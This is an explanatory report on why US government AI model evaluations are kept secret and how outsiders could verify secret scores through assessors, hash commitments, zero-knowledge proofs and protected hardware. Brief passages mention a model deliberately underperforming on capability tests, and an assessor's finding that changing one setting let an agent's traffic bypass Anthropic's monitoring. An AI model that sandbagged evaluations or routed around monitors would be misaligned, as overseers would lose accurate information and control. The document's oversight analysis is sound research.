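In the May announcement, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. This is a count of completed tests, not published reports. The table shows the evaluations that appear on NIST's news lists and the center's own page.

| Model | Testers | Published | Already released when tested? |
|---|---|---|:---:|
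| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | US and UK institutes | November 2024 | No |
| o1 (OpenAI) | US and UK institutes | December 2024 | No |
| Several DeepSeek models | CAISI | September 2025 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | May 2026 | Yes |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | CAISI and the UK institute | July 2026 | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | CAISI | After 16 June 2026 | Yes |

CAISI had published four of these reports by the time of the announcement, which is fewer than one in ten of its evaluations if the lists are complete. The share may be below one in 20, because NIST wrote of 40 "such" evaluations just after describing tests under agreements with developers, and only the two reports from 2024 fit that description.

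The other four reports cover Chinese models that anyone can download. CAISI doesn't need the developers' permission to test them and has no confidential access to protect. The published reports therefore contain almost nothing about the American models CAISI has tested in private since 2024.

### The turn to secrecy in 2026

Within a week of the May announcement, the Commerce Department removed its web page about the three new agreements. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the link showed an error message on 11 May and later led to CAISI's general website. The department gave no reason. The removal hid little information because NIST's version of the announcement is still available.

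On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that gave other agencies the main role in testing models' cyber abilities. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes the planned process. Federal agencies had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for these abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. The next step is a limited release to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together.

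Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* notes that the federal government previously relied on thresholds of computing power. A developer can calculate how much computing power it has used, but it can't compare its model with a classified threshold, so it has to ask the government. Even then, it may not learn everything the testers found. According to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026), the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

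The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models. Binding rules would have to come from Congress, as NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) notes.

A week later, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's summary of the report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. Members of Congress from both parties wrote to the administration about the report.

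CAISI still published some assessments after the reported instruction. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 must have come later, because Z.ai only released the model on 16 June, and the joint report on Kimi K3 appeared in July. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, therefore goes too far in stating that the center has stopped publishing its research. The instruction may have changed little for American models, because the lists include no reports on them after 2024.

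The reports on Chinese models may also have become narrower. In an August letter to the commerce secretary, Representative Ro Khanna cited reports that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although its task under Trump's AI Action Plan was to study these and publish evaluations "as appropriate" (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also asked why CAISI had lost two directors. Collin Burns had served four days in April, and Chris Fall had resigned in July after three months.

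The framework for the voluntary reviews was ready around the beginning of August, when the 60 days ran out. On 4 August, officials discussed it at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration had no plans to publish it. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were.

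Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework is a shallow secret in Scheppele's sense, because the public knows it exists, but an individual review can be a deep secret. The public knows about some reviews because companies chose to mention them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". Forlini reports that Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July, before the framework was ready.

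### The lawsuit over the framework

On 7 August, the non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued four government bodies on 1 September. The organisation also wanted to know which companies took part and what legal authority the government had for the reviews (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It asked the court to order the release of the unclassified material by the end of September, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. A White House spokesperson replied that the government does not have to broadcast information to everyone just because it is unclassified.

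In mid-September, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus received a copy and found nearly everything redacted. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the pages showed little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had been involved. The release included almost nothing about how the government tests models.

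Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the documents naming the trusted partners, the terms for companies that join a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, and the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse. GOLD EAGLE appears to be the clearinghouse that the June order called for to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director, answering for all four defendants, said it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and refused to release any part of them. These details come from *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), published by the little-known website Bot Mutiny and based on the letter and list of records that Protect Democracy posted. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* separately confirms the refusal and adds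 that it came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

| What the government withheld | Records | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 1 | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3, 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 1 | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| Emails and a letter telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared | 28 | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3, 4 |

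Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act protects national security, and Exemption 3 covers information that another law keeps secret, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 protects confidential business information. The government claimed it for the emails because it had drawn the trusted partners from companies' confidential customer lists. Exemption 5 covers internal advice, including communications with the president and with lawyers.

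The first email about trusted partners on the list is dated 25 June, so officials were already clearing partners five weeks before the date on the framework. On legal authority, the government pointed only to the draft order, which includes a discussion with Justice Department lawyers. The list contains no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

The claim under Exemption 5 may depend on whether the framework was final. US courts generally allow agencies to withhold advice that officials gave before a decision, but not the rules they then apply. An official reportedly said the framework was complete by 1 August, but Forlini described the text that companies reviewed on 4 August as a draft.

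Even if Protect Democracy won this point, the government could still rely on its claim that disclosure would cause "grave damage to national security". A judge can read the pages in private to check that claim, but courts usually defer to the government on classified material. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

### Reasons for keeping the results private

A test report could show attackers which model to use and what to use it for. According to Gizmodo, the instruction to CAISI came amid fears that people might use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Senator Budd's office asked for more to be published, but agreed that the government has to consider threats such as the theft of American technology. These risks are a strong reason to withhold working attacks and details of unfixed flaws, but an overall score is much less useful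 to an attacker.

The government has not applied this reasoning consistently. CAISI and the UK institute wrote in July that Kimi K3's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development". Anyone can download Kimi K3, so an attacker could act on this immediately. The warning may still have been justified because defenders needed it too, but defenders also need to know what American models can do once they are on sale.

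Developers may also share more if they trust the government to keep the information private. A company takes a risk when it hands over an unreleased model without safeguards. Under the June order, the government must protect such models against leaks and theft. Jenner & Block call these protections critical for developers, who might otherwise worry that a public records request could expose their work. This concern justifies withholding a company's technical data and perhaps its customer list, but it does little to justify withholding the framework, which the government wrote and applies to many companies.

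A column in Semafor argues that the reviews' real use is to give the government a head start. If testers discover that a new model can break into a common operating system, officials can prepare defences before criminals get the model. Officials may also want to use the model's ability against other countries. The defensive advantage shrinks once the model is public and programmers have repaired the flaws, so it is a better reason to delay a report than to withhold it permanently.

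Secrecy also protects the benchmark from contamination and keeps developers from adjusting a model to score just below the threshold. The agencies could avoid both problems and still publish which abilities they test, who makes the decision and how a developer can challenge it.

### Objections to the secrecy

The Semafor column also raises the main objection to a secret standard, which is that the government doesn't use secret methods to approve medicines or test car safety. AP makes a similar comparison with US crash tests, whose data the government makes public. If the public doesn't know what a model has to do to pass, it can't judge whether the standard is strict enough.

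The standard may not be very strict. Semafor suggests that the government has little to hide because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told AP there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act. For example, a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made while booking. If the tests have such weaknesses, keeping them secret may lead people to trust a government review too much.

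Critics also dispute that the reviews are voluntary. The Center for American Progress makes this argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and Allen writes that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release their products. Both claims go beyond the order's text, which does not authorise a licensing system.

Refusing a review could still have consequences for a company. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, after the company refused to drop limits on military use of its models. In June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two models. Levi and colleagues find no penalty in the order for companies that stay out, but warn that these companies may be at a disadvantage when competing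 for government contracts. The published framework would at least show what the government asks of companies, and smaller developers could find out whether the rules apply to them.

Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics also fear that officials could now soften the center's findings to suit the technology industry. AP gives no example of this, and supporters think the arrangement could bring the center more attention and money. The center has no permanent director and a budget of only $10 million a year, so it is poorly placed to resist pressure. If it doesn't publish a report, outsiders can't check later official statements against it.

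Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told AP that treating model safety as a matter of national security pushes aside other risks, such as those to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The June order supports his point, since its classified benchmark covers only cyber abilities. A company or public authority could not use it to find out whether a model leaks personal data, even if the government published every score.

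Senator Budd argued that open findings also help later researchers, and asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". A government institute with early access to models from several companies could test them all the same way, which would avoid the problem of comparing results like OpenAI's and Irregular's for Astra. Budd also valued CAISI's public comparisons of Chinese and American models because businesses can use them to avoid unsafe products.

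The arguments for and against secrecy mostly concern different documents, so they conflict less than they seem to. The risk of helping attackers applies to technical findings, and the need for confidentiality applies to what companies hand over. The strongest objections are to secrecy about the framework, its legal basis and the names of participating companies. The government could publish much of this without revealing any test results. The trusted partners are a harder case, because their names could reveal a company's customers and help spies choose targets.

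### What the British institute publishes

Britain's AISI also tests models under voluntary arrangements with developers, but it has continued to publish results for named American models. Its report on Claude Mythos Preview included the model's score in the simulated network attack and the test's main limitation. Souly and colleagues also named the Claude models in their case study and published their method.

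AISI decides which results to release and sometimes hides the model's identity. In May 2024, it published results for five models under colour names, so readers could see how the models compared but not which companies had made them. Readers also can't tell whether the published tests are typical of all the tests AISI has run. AISI may publish more than CAISSI partly because it has a larger budget. According to AP, CAISSI has about one-eighth as much money.

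AISI's experience weakens the argument that developers cooperate only if the results stay secret. Anthropic did not make Mythos Preview generally available, so AISI needed the company's help to test it, and the results still became public. In September, Altman told the news site Axios that close work with the American and British institutes would become more important, CBS News reports. But AISI reports only some of its results, so its reports don't show that developers would accept the publication of all of them.

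## Checking a result that stays secret

When a company or government tests a model in private, everyone else has to take its word for the score. An outsider can check the score directly only by repeating the test, which requires both the model and the questions. The developer won't release the model's weights because anyone who has them can copy the model, and the evaluator won't release the questions because developers could train on them.

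There are four ways to check part of a result without repeating the test in public.

| Method | What outsiders can check | Whom they must trust | Does the developer see the questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors under confidentiality | Only what the assessors report | The assessors, and the developer's openness with them | Usually |
| Cryptographic commitment | That nobody changed the questions after the test | The evaluator, for everything else | Depends on how the test is run |
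| Zero-knowledge proof | That a fixed model reached the score on fixed questions | The designers of the proof software | Yes |
| Protected hardware | The same | The maker of the hardware | No |

### Assessors who promise confidentiality

A developer can let a few outsiders examine the model if they promise to keep what they learn secret. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it and time to test it. With "black-box" access, assessors can only send the model questions and read its answers. "Grey-box" access lets them see some of its internal workings and train it further on their own data. "White-box" access lets them see all of its internal activity. The paper combines access, information and time into three levels.

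| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions with fewer safeguards | The developer's standing instructions to the model, and brief statements about its own tests | At least 20 |
| AL2 | Grey-box | A detailed description of how the developer ran its tests | At least 20 |
| AL3 | White-box | Full test reports and transcripts | More than 20 |

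Deeper access is most useful when a model scores badly, because further training may bring out an ability that prompting missed. It also exposes more of the developer's secrets. For example, the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens can reveal parts of its design. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Many evaluators had less than the 20 days given in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had about a week.

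Since March 2026, some assessors have worked inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how an embedded assessor gets roughly the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee. In the first pilot, one person from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The assessor found several previously unknown weaknesses, including one where changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring.

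In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

These pilots covered safeguards and an incident, not a capability score. But an assessor with similar access could learn things about a score that the other three methods can't show, such as how many versions the company tested and how hard its staff tried to elicit the ability.

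The public benefits only if the assessors can report what they found. Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of disclosure:

- The public learns nothing, not even that the assessment took place.
- The assessors announce the assessment, its purpose and its dates, but no findings.
- They publish a summary of their findings, their access and the main limitations.
- They publish a detailed report with their methods and evidence.

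At the lowest level of disclosure, the public does not know that the assessment took place, which makes it a deep secret in Scheppele's sense. Announcing the assessment without its findings makes it a shallow secret, because people know that something is being withheld. However, they may wrongly assume that the assessment found no problems. Some agreements could also let the developer block a report, and the public would then see reports mainly from companies that liked their results.

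METR has published detailed reports, but the companies kept some control over them. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR's wider report on AI risks, which included the Anthropic findings, left out some context without marking each omission. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend detailed reports at least every quarter, with narrow rights to remove sensitive material. Assessors would state whether the missing parts affect their conclusions. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded assessors, and Anthropic's chief executive has also promised them ongoing access.

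Readers still have to trust that the assessors are competent and independent. An assessor who hopes for more work from the company, or a job there, may soften the findings. US law makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work at a bank they supervised, and AI companies could agree to a similar rule. This method also protects the developer's secrets better than the evaluator's. If an assessor types secret questions into a company laptop, the company can read them if it logs activity there.

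### Fixing the questions before the test

An evaluator can prove that it didn't change the questions after seeing the answers, without revealing the questions beforehand. It needs a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 256-bit code. The same file always produces the same code, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one.

Suppose the evaluator has written a file *D* containing 20 multiple-choice questions, the answers and the scoring rules. It proceeds as follows:

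1. It chooses a random 256-bit number, *r*, and keeps it secret.
2. It joins *r* and *D* into one file, computes the code *c* = H(*r*, *D*), and publishes *c* somewhere that records the date reliably.
3. It runs the test and publishes the score.
4. When the questions no longer need to be secret, it publishes *r* and *D*. Anyone can compute the code again and compare it with *c*.

The random number keeps people from guessing the file. Suppose a developer has obtained the questions and the rules but not the answers. With four options per question, there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible answer keys. If *c* depended only on *D*, a computer that tests a billion files a second could try every key in about 18 minutes. With *r* included, the developer would also have to guess *r*, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, far too many to search.

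To swap the questions later, the evaluator would need two different files with the same code. The fastest known way to find them takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which would take roughly ten trillion years on a machine that made a billion billion attempts a second. Both protections assume that nobody finds a shortcut through the hash function, and researchers have found shortcuts through some older ones.

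Carlini and colleagues used hashes in this way for their unpublished reports of software flaws. An evaluator can also hash each question separately, with its own random number, and later reveal only some of the questions. Outsiders can then check a random sample for errors while the rest of the test stays secret. They must choose the sample themselves, only after the evaluator has published all the hashes.

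A commitment doesn't show that the score is correct or that no developer saw the questions early. An evaluator could also commit to ten tests and later reveal only the one with the most convenient result. A public, numbered list of all its commitments would show that the other nine exist.

### Comparing warheads without seeing inside them

To check the score itself, outsiders need evidence about a calculation they aren't allowed to see. Cryptographers began developing zero-knowledge proofs for this purpose in the 1980s. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, turns the idea into a physical measurement, which makes it easier to understand.

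Suppose a country says an object it wants to dismantle is a real warhead. An inspector has to confirm this without learning the warhead's design. The method compares the object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps because the inspector picked it at random from a deployed missile.

1. The country works out in private how many neutrons would pass through a genuine warhead to each of many detectors. Call this number *k* for a particular detector.
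2. It loads that detector in advance with *N* − *k* counts, where *N* is the same publicly known number for every detector. It prepares two identical sets of detectors and doesn't show the inspector what they contain.
3. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the object.
4. A neutron source shines through both. If the object is genuine, each detector ends up with (*N* − *k*) + *k* = *N* counts.
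5. The inspector reads the detectors and accepts the object if all of them show about *N*.

For example, let *N* be 1,000. If 200 neutrons pass through a thick part of the warhead and 700 through a thin part, the country loads the two detectors with 800 and 300 counts. Both end at 1,000, so the inspector can't tell which part was thick. If a fake lets 350 neutrons through the thick part, that detector shows 1,150. Random variation at this level is typically about 32 counts, so the extra 150 stand out. The variation doesn't reveal the design, because the country loads the detectors with the same kind of randomness, which makes the total vary in the same way everywhere.

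The country could try to cheat by loading one set of detectors so that a fake gives the right totals. But the inspector has a 50% chance of placing that set behind the reference warhead, where it gives the wrong totals. If the two sides repeat the procedure ten times with new detectors, a fake has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing every round. The method proves only that the two objects match, so if the reference warhead is a fake, every object that passes is also a fake.

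### Proving a model's score

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer can prove a model's score while keeping its weights secret. The developer publishes a hash of the weights and translates the model's calculation into a long list of equations. It then runs the model on each question and produces a proof that the hidden weights lead to the stated answer. A further proof can combine these into an overall score without showing the public the individual answers, and the questions can stay hidden too. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) describes a version that publishes only hashes of the weights and the inputs.

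The checker doesn't have to repeat the calculation, because random spot checks can expose an error anywhere in it. Most of a language model's computing time goes to multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the developer claims *AB* = *C*, where each table has *n* rows and *n* columns. The checker picks a random column of numbers, *v*, and tests whether *A*(*Bv*) = *Cv*. This takes about 3*n*² multiplications, while computing *AB* in the usual way takes *n*³. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number *p*, a wrong *C* passes with probability at most 1/*p*. Modern proof systems use more elaborate checks of this kind and combine them with commitments, so the checker never handles the secret tables.

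Producing the proof takes the most computation. *DiFR* (2025) and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) report how long this takes for an earlier system, zkLLM. Two newer systems appeared in November 2026. Solberg (2026) presents one in *Sable*, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes the other.

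| Model | Parameters | System | One proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|
| Small image classifier | 20,000 | South and colleagues | One image | 3 seconds |
| nanoGPT | 250,000 | South and colleagues | One token | 46 minutes |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | zkLLM | One pass through the model | 6 minutes |
| Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | zkLLM | One pass through the model | 13 minutes |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | Sable | 4,096 tokens | 93 seconds |
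| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | FlashProve | A request of 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds |

The researchers used different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable. The time for FlashProve is an average calculated from its speed of 110 tokens per second, and Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. Still, better methods have clearly mattered more than model size. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 14.3 hours for an earlier system to prove 1,000 tokens from Maverick. Within a single system, proving time can also grow more slowly than model size. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which concerns proofs about training, models with 104 times as many parameters took 8.3 times as long to prove, not counting the commitment to the weights.

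A proof is now affordable for a short written exam. With Sable, proving 500 answers of 4,096 tokens each would take about 13 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $32 at the price Solberg gives. FlashProve needs 70 to 95 times as much processor time as running the model normally.

Proving the result of a long agent test is much harder. AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens in its simulated network attack, while FlashProve handles only 1,024 tokens of context and the longest Sable proof covered 16,384. A proof of the model's outputs also doesn't show that the simulated network responded correctly or that the grader judged the attack fairly. Similarly, South and colleagues point out that a complete proof of a coding test would also have to cover running the model's code.

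These proofs don't guarantee secrecy either. Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and Infobae reports Anthropic's warning that the time it takes to produce a proof might leak information about the weights. The developer also has to see the questions to run the model and build the proof, so an evaluator who wants to reuse the questions would need another method.

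Both new systems prove something about a copy of the model converted to calculate only with whole numbers. Ordinary models use rounded decimals, and their results can vary slightly with the hardware. Solberg found that the converted Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. On two exams, though, converted versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. A proof about the copy can be good evidence of the original's overall score, even when individual answers differ.

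Weaker guarantees take much less computing time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes that the developer commit to a record of the whole calculation and reveal only a small part of it for checking. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof of the same model. But the revealed part includes some of the weights, and the method depends on a different model leaving a noticeably different record.

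### Running the test in protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area whose memory is encrypted, so even the computer's owner can't read it. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use such hardware to keep the model secret from the evaluator and the questions secret from the developer.

1. The protected area starts a program that anyone can inspect and creates a new encryption key.
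2. The hardware signs a statement containing a hash of the program and the key. Its signing key can't be extracted, so both sides can check that the statement is genuine.
3. The developer encrypts the model with a key that only the protected area can recover, and the evaluator does the same with the questions and the grading code.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the total score.
5. The hardware signs a second statement that links the score to hashes of the model, the questions and the grading code. It goes into a public log.

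Schnabl and colleagues tried this on Amazon's cloud with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B and 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The protected model produced 1.84 tokens per second, while an uncompressed version on an ordinary graphics processor produced 202.

The protected test cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a graphics processor. The paper's summary gives a figure of 21.7 times, but according to the prices in its results, that is the cost on an ordinary processor without protection. Most of the increase comes from using this slower type of processor, since protection only multiplied the cost by 2.2. The researchers expect an overhead as low as five times with graphics processors that support protected computing, but at the time, several of these could not yet be combined to run one large model.

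The public must trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack protected hardware. The evaluator could run the same test on hardware from several makers, which would make the score harder to forge but also give a thief more chances to steal the model or the questions. Suppose there are three makers, and the hardware from each has an independent 5% chance of being secretly broken. If outsiders accept a score only when all three machines agree, a forger needs all three to be broken, and the probability of that is about 1 in 8,000. A thief needs only one to be broken, and the probability of that rises from 5% with one maker to 14% with three.

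### What a valid proof can still miss

A proof of a test result can't show that the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's ability. This matters little when the score is high, because the model must have been able to solve the problems unless it had memorised the answers. But a low score may mean only that the prompts were poor, the safeguards were on or the model deliberately underperformed. A developer that wants to show its model is harmless could run a weak test and honestly prove the result. Proofs are therefore least helpful for the dangerous abilities that worry governments most, because the reassuring result in those tests is a low score.

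A proof can also confirm the exact score on a test whose questions contain errors, as it could have for FrontierMath before Epoch corrected it. A proof of one score doesn't show how many other versions the developer tested. Finding these problems requires someone who understands the subject to examine the questions and someone with access to the developer's records to look for missing tests.

The developer may also serve a different model from the one it tested. Users can guard against this by asking for a proof that a particular answer came from the model with the published hash. South and colleagues suggest asking at random, since proving every answer would take a lot of computation. If a company secretly used another model for 5% of its answers, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of catching it.

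This works only if the company serves users the same converted model that its proofs cover. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way matched the first choices of FlashProve's converted model at every token. An honest company that served the ordinary version would therefore fail an exact check. Even when the weights match, the company can change the model's instructions, tools and filters, which affect what the model can do for a user, so the hash would have to cover these too.

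## What developers publish about their tests and what they hold back

Developers rarely offer proofs of their scores, so outsiders mostly depend on companies' system cards. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes one dangerous-capability test in some detail. The two names refer to the same model with different safeguards.

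### One test in one card

Anthropic tested whether the model could replace the few specialists able to develop new biological or chemical weapons, a threshold it calls CB-2. One of the tests involves designing RNA, a molecule related to DNA. The model is given a set of RNA sequences and a laboratory score for each, but not what was measured. It must predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that score as high as possible. Designing such sequences is an early step towards several kinds of weapon.

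Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, had already given the task to 57 people who work on machine learning in biology and who were to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts, each with a graphics processor, a million tokens and a two-hour limit on tool use. Dyno graded the model's work by the same rules as the people's. Anthropic calls the result notable if the model's average score beats 75% of the people, and its second benchmark is an average that beats the best person.

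The model passed the lower benchmark in both prediction and design. In prediction it also beat the 90th percentile of the people, and one of its eight attempts beat the best person. Anthropic concludes that the model "matches the top US labor-market performers", which is fair if "top" means roughly the best tenth, or about six of the 57 people. The single best attempt is weaker evidence, because the best of eight equally good attempts lies about 1.4 standard deviations above their average through luck alone, by the formula for private variants on Arena.

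### Measured against a reporting standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, proposes a reporting standard that lists what readers need to know about a chemical or biological test. The team consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard is for judging the report, not the test, so a full description of a poor test can still meet it. The table compares the standard's six groups of criteria with Anthropic's account of the RNA test.

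| STREAM's criteria | What Anthropic states | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The danger, and which scores count as notable | A sample task, and a score that would settle whether the danger exists |
| Test and scoring | How Dyno scored predictions and designs | The number of RNA sequences |
| Model and elicitation | The model version, tools, time and tokens | The prompt |
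| Model's performance | The number of attempts, charts of the scores, and results under a second set of conditions | Exact averages with margins of error |
| Human baseline | The number of people, their field and their time limit | How Dyno recruited them |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, the reasons for it and some remaining doubts | How long staff had to interpret the results before release |

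Anthropic calls the people "candidates" at one point, which suggests that they were applying for jobs and had a good reason to try hard, but Anthropic doesn't say so.

The gap in elicitation is more serious because it could change the result. Under the second set of conditions, the model had 24 hours instead of two, twice as many tokens and eight graded reports by an earlier model, and it did better on every measure. Anthropic changed all three at once, so readers can't tell whether the extra time and tokens alone would have raised the score. If they would have, the main result understates what the model can do.

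STREAM also asks developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. Anthropic describes the RNA test as necessary but insufficient evidence, so even a perfect score would not have put the model over the CB-2 threshold. The company decided that Mythos 5.1 falls below the threshold, mainly because experts who worked with it found few new ideas and poor strategic judgement. The biology experts gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Anthropic publishes both the scale and the disagreement, as STREAM recommends.

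The card is less clear about which version of the model was used in each test. It says that all the tests in its risk chapter used the final version, but two pages later it says that several scores come from an earlier version with its refusals removed. The RNA test did use the final version.

### Runs and versions that go unreported

Anthropic says it usually tests several versions during training and considers the trend as well as the final result. For the RNA test, it compares Mythos 5.1 with older models but gives no scores for the unfinished versions. STREAM calls for the number of runs and the exact version behind a published score, but its checklist has no item for the scores of other versions.

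*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers more of a test's history. Its framework, derived from a review of 52 papers, has five stages: design, preparation, execution, later use and publication. The framework includes plans registered before the test, pilot runs, logs of each run, differences between runs and access to the data.

Reuel and colleagues' website fills in part of their framework automatically from public sources. Pilot runs and changes made during a test usually leave no public trace, so the researchers rely on separate records for these, such as preregistration, in which testers publish their plan beforehand. The site therefore doesn't show runs that a developer never mentions. Developers can add whether a newer version has replaced a model, but this doesn't reveal how unreleased versions scored. An empty field shows that information is missing, but not whether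 a contract forbids publishing it.

The site is better at showing how little developers report about the results they do publish. It covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test is missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. Only one party has reported how a model did on a benchmark in 98.2% of cases. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the site's 5% threshold about half the time. Many of these are ordinary benchmarks, so the figures don't describe dangerous-capability tests in particular.

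### Whether openness has risen or fallen

In 2025, developers released some important models before publishing a model card, or without publishing one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March, about three weeks before its model card. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which it had tested anonymously as Quasar Alpha. OpenAI argued that the model did not need a system card because it was not a frontier model.

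As of 2026, Anthropic publishes a system card with each release, and OpenAI has published them for GPT-5.6 and Astra. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists later corrections. Four days after the first set, Anthropic lowered one score from 70.7% to 70.6%. It also changed its description of an earlier promise from "all future models" above a certain ability to "all future frontier models", to match the promise's original wording. The second change matters more, because the promise covers fewer models than the card first suggested.

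The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures openness more broadly, giving developers one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose, from training data to energy use. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked companies to submit reports and collected the information themselves for six that didn't.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
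|---|---:|---:|---:|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored 95 in the latest edition, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Compared with 2024, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5.

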